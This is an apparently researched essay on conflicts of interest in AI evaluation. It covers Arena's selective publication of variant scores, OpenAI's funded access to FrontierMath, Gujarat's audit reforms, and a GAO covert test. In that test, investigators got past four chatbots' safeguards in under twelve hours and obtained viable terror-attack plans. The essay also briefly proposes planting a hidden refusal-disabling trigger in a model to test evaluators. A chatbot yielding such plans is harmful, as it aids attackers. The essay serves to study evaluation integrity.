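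A model's statement about who made it is imperfect evidence. Some of Arena's own experimental systems claimed to be ChatGPT. One of the variants attributed to Meta named its maker 73 times, but a few did so only once or twice. The figure of 27 could therefore be slightly wrong, although *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the operators confirmed they had helped Meta test models before Llama 4. More importantly, Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among its variants.

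"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses simulations to estimate the possible gain from selective publication. In one, a developer tested variants of differing quality with an average score of 1,200, and the best of 20 scored about 50 points above that average. (A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which doesn't match the main text or the appendix.) In another, a developer with weaker models overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted one.

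The researchers also ran a small live experiment. Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena, and they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In the first result, the 17-point gap between identical models is what chance would produce, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer that published only the higher score, 1,069, would have benefited from that chance error.

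The researchers disclosed that Cohere competed with the companies the study criticised. They began the work after noticing that Arena seemed to show a Cohere model to users less often than its rivals' models. This conflict of interest gives readers reason to examine the researchers' choices closely, but it doesn't change the mathematical effect of choosing the best score from several tests.

### The operators' reply

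Arena disputed most of the findings, and some of its objections are good.

It argued that the simulated gain had nothing to do with its site, because the researchers had chosen how much the variants differed, which determined the result. In its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by only about 11 points, and the gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in. The operators' best point seems to be in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, which adds that the simulation mixed two effects: finding a model that really is better, and picking a score that happened to be too high. They consider the first a proper use of a benchmark.

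Arena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them, but nobody had claimed that they differed.

Arena also denied having an unstated policy or favouring large companies. It pointed to its policy of March 2024 and said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected only some developers knew they could submit several variants.

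The two sides also disagreed about who received Arena's data. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that models with publicly downloadable weights but more restrictive licences received another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure. OpenAI and Google received about 20% each. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

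Developers can use this data to train models that do well on Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared them with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons. The version whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but its score on a general knowledge test was slightly lower. Arena replied that an AI judge had decided these comparisons, so the experiment could not show that the model would gain as much with human voters. The gain with human voters could indeed be a different size, but the experiment still gives some reason to think that a model can improve on Arena's kind of question without improving more generally.

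Arena now has a commercial interest in this argument, because it could lose customers if it adopted a rule that annoyed large developers. LMArena (2026) announced in January that its paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses were earning more than $30 million at an annual rate. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that used its evaluations to improve their models.

### The best of several scores

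Suppose Alder trains several variants of a model, and Arena's voters would like them all equally well. Alder tests them all, publishes the highest score and says nothing about the rest.

The calculation assumes that each variant gets 3,000 independent votes against opponents of about equal strength. The formula from Singh and colleagues then gives the random error in each score a standard deviation of 347.4/√3,000, or 6.34 points. The calculation also assumes that these errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are independent of one another.

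With one variant, the error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected overstatement is zero. With three, the published score is too low only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The expected overstatement is the average value of the largest error:

| Variants tested | Largest error, on average, in standard deviations | Expected overstatement | Chance that the published score is too high |
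|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.4 points | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 points | 99.9% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 points | almost 100% |

So publishing only the best score from 27 equally good variants would overstate the model's score by about 13 points. This would raise its predicted win rate against an equally good opponent from 50% to 51.8%. The effect is small, but four models fell within the 17-point gap between the scores of Cohere's identical copies. The effect is also larger with fewer votes. With 1,000 votes per variant, the expected overstatement for 27 variants is 22 points.

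For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the same method gives about 14 points. Arena's figure was 11, and Singh and colleagues' approximation gives nearly 18. The two sides' estimates differ by only a few points when the variants are equally good.

### Rules that remove the overstatement

Before testing, Alder could promise to publish every result. The top score would still be too high, but readers could see that it was the highest of 27. They could also take the average of all 27, which has no upward bias and a standard error of only 1.2 points. If Alder published only one score, readers who suspected there were others could discount it, but they couldn't tell by how much without knowing the number of tests.

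Alder could instead choose the winner, test it again with new voters and publish only the second score. Errors in the first round influenced the choice but don't affect the second score, so the expected overstatement is zero. This holds only if Alder accepts the second score whatever it is. If Alder can keep retesting until it gets a score it likes, the published score will again be too high on average.

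Adding new votes to the old ones is less effective. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner's score is initially overstated by an expected 12.7 points. After another 2,000 votes, the old ones still make up three-fifths of the total, so about 7.6 points remain. Reducing the overstatement to one point would take roughly 35,000 new votes. Arena is right that new votes eventually remove the bias, but they may not do so before a new model's launch publicity is over.

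Alder could also name one variant in advance as its official entry. It would then have only one score to report, so it could not bias the result by choosing among several.

### Choosing a model and advertising its score

Private testing helps a developer choose a better model when the variants really differ. Suppose the true scores of Alder's 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random error is still 6.34. On average, the winner's measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant's, with about 38 of those points due to real improvement and 4 to luck. Alder has good reason to use this information, and its customers benefit if it releases the winner. The Logic, a Canadian news site, quoted the operators' argument that testing shows developers "which variant our community likes best".

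Most of the 50-point gain in Singh and colleagues' simulation probably reflects a real improvement in the model rather than a false score. Their complaint about fairness is still reasonable, because a rival that doesn't know it may test 27 variants doesn't have the same chance to improve its model.

The score misleads when a company advertises it as if it came from a single test. It also misleads when customers get a different model from the one tested, as happened with Llama 4. The version in second place was an experimental one that Meta had customised to appeal to voters, not the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change their policy. Publishing the scores of all 27 variants would not have fixed this, because customers needed a test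 of the model they were getting.

### The current policy

Arena's rules, last updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), still allow a developer to test several variants before release, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. They set no fixed limit on the number of variants. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena adopted neither proposal.

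Arena did start marking scores as preliminary if it collected votes on a model before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the public version. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised this label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and had set the number of new votes required at 2,000. The current policy covers any model tested anonymously but gives no number. It also doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count in the final score, so it is unclear how much of the overstatement remains.

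A developer that wants a score shortly before launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest the model. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the result. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

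### What voters are told

Arena's *FAQ* says that models with codenames are unreleased and that companies use the feedback to decide which ones to develop further. It warns users that Arena may share their conversations with developers after removing identifying details, and advises them to leave out sensitive information. This is reasonable notice for a low-risk activity.

The FAQ is less clear about private scores. It says a model's score joins the leaderboard if the model meets Arena's requirements and "the company's criteria for public release". A careful reader can infer that other scores stay private. Someone who votes to contribute to a public ranking may not realise that she is also doing unpaid market research for a company that will keep the result to itself. Arena could explain this in one sentence beside the voting buttons.

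### Lessons for safety tests

The arithmetic applies to any test with random error, but a developer that wants its model to look safe will choose the lowest score on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose ten variants of Alder's model would each complete 60% of a very large set of computer intrusion tasks, and Alder tests each variant on 100 of them. The lowest of the ten results will be about 52% on average. If Alder published only that result, its model would look less capable than it is. The same could happen if Alder hired ten evaluators to test one model and published only the mildest report.

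The same remedies apply to pre-release evaluations, but a retest is harder to arrange. Arena can collect thousands of new votes after a launch, while an outside evaluator may have only a week with a model before release. If the first result understated the risks, people may be harmed before anyone corrects it.

Averages also matter less in safety testing. If nine evaluators fail to get past a model's safeguards and the tenth succeeds, the tenth result proves that a weakness exists, and the other nine results don't cancel it out. A developer that publishes only one of the nine failed attempts hides the most important finding, and no statistical adjustment would let readers recover it.

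Arena's scores are weak evidence about safety. They measure which answer people prefer, and some voters may prefer a model that answers a dangerous question to one that refuses. They also compare models only with each other, so a whole generation of models could become more dangerous without the rankings changing. A safety evaluator shouldn't copy Arena's practice of giving developers the conversations from tests of their models, for the same reason that AISI wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests.

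## Who chooses and pays the tester

A developer can also pay for the creation of a test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) in advanced mathematics. FrontierMath measures ability rather than danger, but the dispute over it left an unusually full record of what OpenAI received for its money and who knew about it.

### OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath from original problems written by mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The problems have to stay secret so that no model can learn the answers in training.

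The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could read the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else and OpenAI's permission to tell the public who had paid.

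Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of it. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed a score of just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the benchmark's paper. Epoch had not mentioned the company in the four earlier versions, and it did not explain in the new one that OpenAI owned the questions and could read most of the answers.

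In January 2025, a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained about this on the internet forum LessWrong, in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or work on them in common online tools. They could easily have assumed that these precautions kept the problems away from AI companies. The contractor believed that even some of the paper's named authors had not known about the funding.

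Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied with an apology. He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder, or revealing the funder's access to the data, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, and it had not said which one.

Epoch AI later added that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. So OpenAI's terms explain why the mathematicians didn't know the company's name, but not why many didn't know an AI company was involved. Had they known, they could have asked what the sponsor would see and refused to take part if Epoch wouldn't answer.

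This probably mattered a good deal to some contributors. Commenters on the LessWrong post argued that people had written problems hoping to warn the world about dangerous progress, and wouldn't have done it to help a company make progress faster. Others thought the public benefit of a good benchmark outweighed the help it gave OpenAI. Contributors could have weighed this for themselves if Epoch had told them in time.

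### Whether OpenAI's access distorted the score

OpenAI wanted a high score, had most of the answers, and influenced when the public would learn that it had them. This is evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the score was wrong.

OpenAI could have distorted the score most directly by training o3 on the solutions. Besiroglu said the company had agreed not to, but only verbally. One of the mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it and developers often don't notice what is in their training data. Another commenter thought a written promise would still be useful, because a company that broke it would face more legal risk if an employee spoke out.

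A developer that promises not to train on the problems can also still use them to choose its training methods. Suppose Alder trains twenty small experimental models, each by a different method, runs them all on the benchmark, and uses the best method for its next big model. None of the models has trained on the questions, but the questions have still influenced the final product. Part of the improvement in its score will be real mathematical skill, and part will be a good fit to this particular test, much as with the many variants on Arena. Alder has also gained a research tool that its rivals don't have. If Epoch had kept the questions and marked only finished models, Alder would have got a few scores a year, too few to guide daily research.

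OpenAI denied using the problems to guide its work on o1 or o3. The dates give this some support, because the version of the benchmark that Epoch thinks OpenAI may have used is dated 26 November 2024, only 24 days before the announcement. However, OpenAI could have received some of the problems earlier.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine. But he said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. Epoch was still preparing those problems in January, so its only means of checking the score independently wasn't ready when OpenAI announced the result.

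Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. The model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had claimed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software, or a different set of problems (180, against 290 in Epoch's test).

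The change of problems probably can't explain the gap by itself. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set still included all 180 and o3 had solved only the same 45, it would have scored 15.5%. Differences in computing power or software therefore probably account for some of the gap. Memorised answers are a poor explanation, because they would have helped o3 in Epoch's test too.

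The held-out problems allow a better check, because a model that has benefited from OpenAI's access should do better on problems whose solutions the company has than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. Tiers 1–3 are the main set of problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI commissioned afterwards.

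| Set | What OpenAI could see | Problems | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | problems and solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | problems only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | problems and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | neither | 20 | 55% |

The model did ten points better in Tiers 1–3 on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but thirty points worse on such problems in Tier 4. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. The Tiers 1–3 result is compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 4 points to an advantage of about 25. For Tier 4, an exact test gives roughly a 7% chance of a result this lopsided if access made no difference. Within each tier, the problems with solutions available to OpenAI may also differ in difficulty from the others.

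GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, fits the same pattern. It solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, and five of the eight were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If access had no effect and the problems were equally difficult, about three of the eight would be expected to be held out.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI's access raised its scores, but Epoch could easily have missed a moderate effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage, it would need around 390 problems in each group, and the whole benchmark has only 338. A held-out set of about 50 problems can show that a model has memorised the answers wholesale, but not that its developer has gained a few points by tuning its methods.

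By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising a score of 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. If that covers all 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private, the model missed only one, so it must have solved almost all the held-out problems. It could not have done that by memorising the solutions OpenAI had.

FrontierMath scores have had other faults unrelated to OpenAI's funding. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved one very hard problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known the paper existed.

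The secrecy still did harm, even if every score was right. People want an independent benchmark so that they can believe a surprising result, and o3's was very surprising. Romer, an economist, wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that many people found the jump from 2% to 25% "literally unbelievable". He describes OpenAI's access as something it got in return for secret payments, while Epoch says more mildly that the buyer of commissioned work typically owns it. Both descriptions fit the known terms, but a buyer doesn't normally announce its own result on a test that the public believes nobody in the industry has seen.

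### Epoch's later practice

Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access to the public, and to contributors before they agree to take part. The benchmark's page now carries a notice that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also publishes exact counts of what OpenAI can see, and the comparison above would be impossible without them.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists its donors and clients up to October 2026. Most of the money comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has given about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has also worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it carried out a FrontierMath data audit with OpenAI in 2026. When considering a client, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

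This is much better than what contributors got in 2024. The page shows that Epoch works for OpenAI, but it gives no amounts for the company contracts, so readers can't tell how much money Epoch would lose if OpenAI left. It may also omit contracts worth less than $30,000.

In the data audit, a developer has a strong reason to help find wrong answers in the key that lower its model's score, but less reason to look for problems that its model solved by a shortcut. If Alder reported only the wrong answers that lowered its score, the score would rise even though each correction was right. Epoch could prevent this by checking every problem, regardless of how any model had scored on it.

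Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies. It reasons that if AI does very well, its work will matter most and the investments will pay for more of it. This is a sensible hedge for a charity, but it gives Epoch a small financial interest in good news about the companies it measures. The conflict would be more serious if Epoch held a large stake in one developer and none in that developer's rivals.

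### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

FrontierMath is a single case, so it can't show what would have happened if somebody else had paid. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to answering that kind of question. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose, paid and checked environmental auditors.

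Gujarat had required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing a false report.

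Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator didn't believe the reports, so it only skimmed them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. It ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and the new system had four parts:

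- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The study calls these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

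The researchers also had independent engineers run backchecks at some plants under the old system. The engineers found that about 56% of readings met the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 84%. So roughly 29% of all readings falsely showed compliance. For soot and dust, the auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, when the true figure was 41%. Almost three-quarters of the reported readings for these particles fell just under the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low as to look suspicious.

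False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Better auditors don't seem to explain the improvement. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second), and the same firm reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The honesty of some Gujarat auditors' reports therefore depended on who had hired them. This matters for AI testing, where debates about conflicts of interest often turn into debates about whether particular people are honest.

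About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely plants' readings varied. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research centre, gives the reduction as 28%. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most.

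The dirtiest plants also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit. The regulator was able and willing to act on such reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, and software now picks the auditor so that neither the plant nor an official can. In the experiment, the auditors' fees came from money raised for the study. Plants now pay the fees themselves, but at a fixed price, so they can't offer an auditor more for a better report.

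### The four changes worked together

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. It would be a mistake to cite the 80% as the effect of random assignment or central payment alone.

The researchers think the parts support one another, and their reasoning is persuasive. If auditors had received more money with no backchecks, they could have pocketed it and gone on inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, the auditors could have profited from a reputation for leniency, which would have worked against the backchecks. If auditors had been randomly assigned at the old price, they would not have had enough money to take the measurements. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had a further effect in the second year, but this evidence is weaker because the bonus was not randomly assigned.

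A larger experiment could have separated the effects by testing every combination of the four changes, sixteen in all. With 473 plants, each combination would have had only about 30, probably too few to learn how the changes interact.

### Differences between factories and AI models

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI testing differs from pollution auditing in several important ways.

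Gujarat's auditors and backcheckers used the same equipment to measure the same pollutants at the same outlet, so a systematic difference between their readings probably meant that someone had made numbers up. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model, for instance by treating cheating differently, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol showed. An evaluator whose pay depended on matching a second team's figure might copy that team's methods, including its mistakes.

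Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that may offer a way round this problem. Whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI testing, a public body could plant a fault in a model, such as a hidden phrase that switches off its refusals, and secretly include that model among an evaluator's ordinary assignments. An evaluator who often missed planted faults would be a poor choice for real evaluations. This would test skill and effort together, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

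Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all certified for the same job. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier AI model, and they specialise, so it would make no sense to assign a biosecurity group at random to test for computer intrusion skills. A lottery could work within each speciality, but if only two groups can do a certain test, Alder has a good chance of getting the one it prefers.

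The biggest difference is that Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit. If Alder takes part by choice, it can leave when the lottery assigns it a strict evaluator. The companies that left would then mainly be those that most needed strict evaluation. A voluntary scheme could require Alder to commit to several years of assignments before the first draw, with a public announcement if it withdrew. Alder could still leave, but its customers would know.

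### Remedies for different conflicts

A remedy can work well against one conflict and do nothing about another. The main ones compare as follows:

| Remedy | Conflict it addresses | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding | readers and contributors don't know who paid | the tester still wants the next contract |
| Pooled funding | one developer can reward or punish the tester | the tester may favour the whole industry that fills the pool |
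| Assigned evaluators | developers shop for leniency | an assigned tester may still be careless or take a bribe |
| Repeat checks | false or lazy reports go unnoticed | both teams may share a bias or a bad method |
| Limits on shares and job moves | the tester's staff gain if the developer does well | friendships, and loyalty to a former employer |
| Protected publication | the developer can suppress a bad result | the tester may soften the report to keep its access |

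Disclosure is the easiest arrangement to make, and it should come first, because people can't judge the others until they know about them. It also has to come early enough to be useful. The FrontierMath paper did not name OpenAI until the day the company announced o3, when the mathematicians had already done their work. Even with disclosure, readers who learn that Alder paid for a favourable report don't know how much less to trust it.

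FrontierMath also shows why a funding statement should cover more than money, including who owns the test, who can read the questions and answers, and who can stop publication. OpenAI's funding would have worried people far less if the company had received only the published scores in return. Under its contract, Epoch could publish a bad score for an OpenAI model but couldn't disclose that OpenAI owned the questions.

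With pooled funding, a tester's income doesn't depend on any one company. Suppose Alder and four competitors each pay a fixed yearly sum into a fund, and the fund pays for every evaluation. A harsh report on Alder then won't lose the tester any money, provided that Alder can't withdraw its contribution in protest or sit on the committee that hires testers. All five companies may still prefer a lenient tester, so somebody else should choose. Governments can pay instead, but then the tester has to worry about political pressure, as CAISSI does.

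Users could also pay for testing. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Investors have good reason to want accurate ratings, since they can lose money on bad ones. Large customers such as banks might pay for AI evaluations for the same reason. But the people a dangerous model might harm often aren't its customers, so a test that customers paid for might concentrate on reliability and neglect weapons risks.

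In the earlier section on independent evaluators, an evaluator softens a finding if *pL* is greater than *qR*. If an outside body assigns the evaluator, a harsh report no longer loses it the next job, so *p* falls towards zero. A repeat check raises *q*, the chance that someone catches a softened report. The evaluator might still want to stay on good terms with people it likes, but it would have much less to lose by being honest.

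Repeat checks work best when the developer doesn't know they are coming. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their auditors' visits and could have run their cleaning equipment just for those visits. Alder could likewise give its evaluator a more carefully guarded version of its model than the one it sells. A second team could test for this after launch by buying ordinary customer accounts and repeating part of the work. To check findings that depended on an unreleased version or on Alder's internal records, the second team would need its own access to them.

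Limits on shareholding are easy to write and don't cost much. An evaluator's staff can sell their shares in Alder, or the evaluator can keep shareholders off Alder's tests. Rules on job moves are harder, because evaluators such as AISI recruit from the companies they test. A permanent ban on working for any company they have tested would drive good people away. A one-year wait before joining such a company would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, and an evaluator could keep new recruits away from their old company's models for the same period.

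Even good rules of this kind may not make people impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial, even if they mean to. Their own results are more hopeful, since the auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But Gujarat's auditors spent only about a day at a plant per visit. An evaluator who works at an AI company's offices for months will form much closer ties, though rotating staff might help.

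Such reforms can be hard to pass, as American finance shows. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, supported a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but it wasn't adopted. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

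### State bills and the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Regular audits would stop a developer from avoiding outside scrutiny altogether, but Gujarat had regular audits by outside firms for more than a decade, and they produced very little reliable information. Whether Illinois's audits are more reliable will depend largely on who can choose and dismiss the auditors. If Alder hires its own each year, an auditor who wants the next contract will have much the same reason to be lenient as auditors in Gujarat had. The state could counter this by repeating a sample of the audits.

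Two California bills took different approaches in the versions that lawmakers considered in 2025. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection could be worth far more to Alder than a favourable line in a system card, so it might persuade a company to accept a demanding test. It would also make a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. If developers can choose among several certifiers, the state has to watch them closely and withdraw approval from any that pass unsafe systems.

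AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Gujarat's auditors also needed official certificates, but that didn't stop the false reports. A register is most useful when combined with repeat checks, which give the state evidence for deciding whom to remove.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the companies' own promises. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. A company that signs may gain some public trust and a better argument against compulsory rules.

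An external auditor who answers to a committee of the company's board would be more independent than one who answers to the team launching the product, since directors have wider duties and less at stake in a particular release. But the directors also want the company to do well. If they disliked an auditor's report and replaced the auditor, the public would have no legal means of objecting under the accord, which is voluntary and can't be enforced in court.

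## Tests run without the developer's agreement

An evaluator that can't reach an agreement with a developer can still test whatever the developer offers to the public. It can open a customer account or, if the model is downloadable, run a copy on its own computers. Such tests usually come too late to affect the launch, but the developer has no say in what they cover or what the evaluator publishes.

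### A covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, normally checks how well government agencies do their work, but on 18 November 2026 it published a report, GAO-27-108814, on whether popular chatbots would help someone plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had requested the report. The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. The developers didn't know about the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

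GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick four widely used American products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about economic harm from an attack on the electricity grid, and it tested each product once in spring 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 series. All of these were already on the market, so the tests could not inform the decision to launch them.

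All four products refused some requests, but the investigators got past each one's safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk reports that they combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble plans, then checked the plans through research, surveillance and consultations with experts. GAO judged the plans largely viable but did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes some mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event.

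### How much four trials can show

One successful attempt shows that a product's safeguards can fail, but gives very little information about how often they fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. GAO agreed with Anthropic that its own tests had too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between products.

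Comparing the products properly would have taken far more work. Suppose investigators could get a plan from one product in 60% of attempts and from another in 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 80 attempts on each product, all using the same scenario. At up to 12 hours per attempt, that could take nearly 1,000 hours per product.

GAO labelled the products A to D and didn't reveal which one gave which answers. This was fair to the companies, because readers would have ranked them on results that might have come from luck or an easier scenario. But it also removed most of the commercial pressure that a public test can create. Customers can't use the report to find the safest chatbot, and a developer with unusually good safeguards gets no credit for them.

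A more serious weakness seems to be that GAO didn't compare the products with ordinary internet research. Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift over existing tools. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes GAO as writing that the details were "not novel" and that many were available online. GAO thought the products had done in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months. This may well be right, but GAO didn't give a second team the same scenarios and only a search engine, so it had no measurement to support the claim. It accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the investigation.

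OpenAI also objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, their outside sources and GAO's own analysis. Experienced investigators may have filled gaps that would have stopped a beginner. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that an attacker could use, which doesn't show how much of the plan came from ChatGPT.

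### What the companies received

The companies could respond before publication, and GAO included their letters in its report. All four said their products had improved since the test.

OpenAI supported this with its own test. It replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GPT-6 Astra also refused the requests that had led to three responses OpenAI considered breaches of its policies. GAO's report did not verify these results. They are also weak evidence about a determined attacker, because OpenAI repeated a fixed list of requests written for an older model, and an attacker would try something else after a refusal.

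Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings. It asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had good reason to keep its prompts out of a public report, but that reason applies much less to sharing them with the company that has to fix the fault.

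GAO's 2007 account of its covert work, *Investigative Operations*, describes a "corrective action briefing", in which investigators tell an organisation that they have secretly tested it, share the results and, if necessary, suggest remedies. In one covert test, investigators with counterfeit documents carried radioactive material across both the northern and southern US borders. A private briefing of this kind would give Anthropic what it asked for without publishing a guide for attackers.

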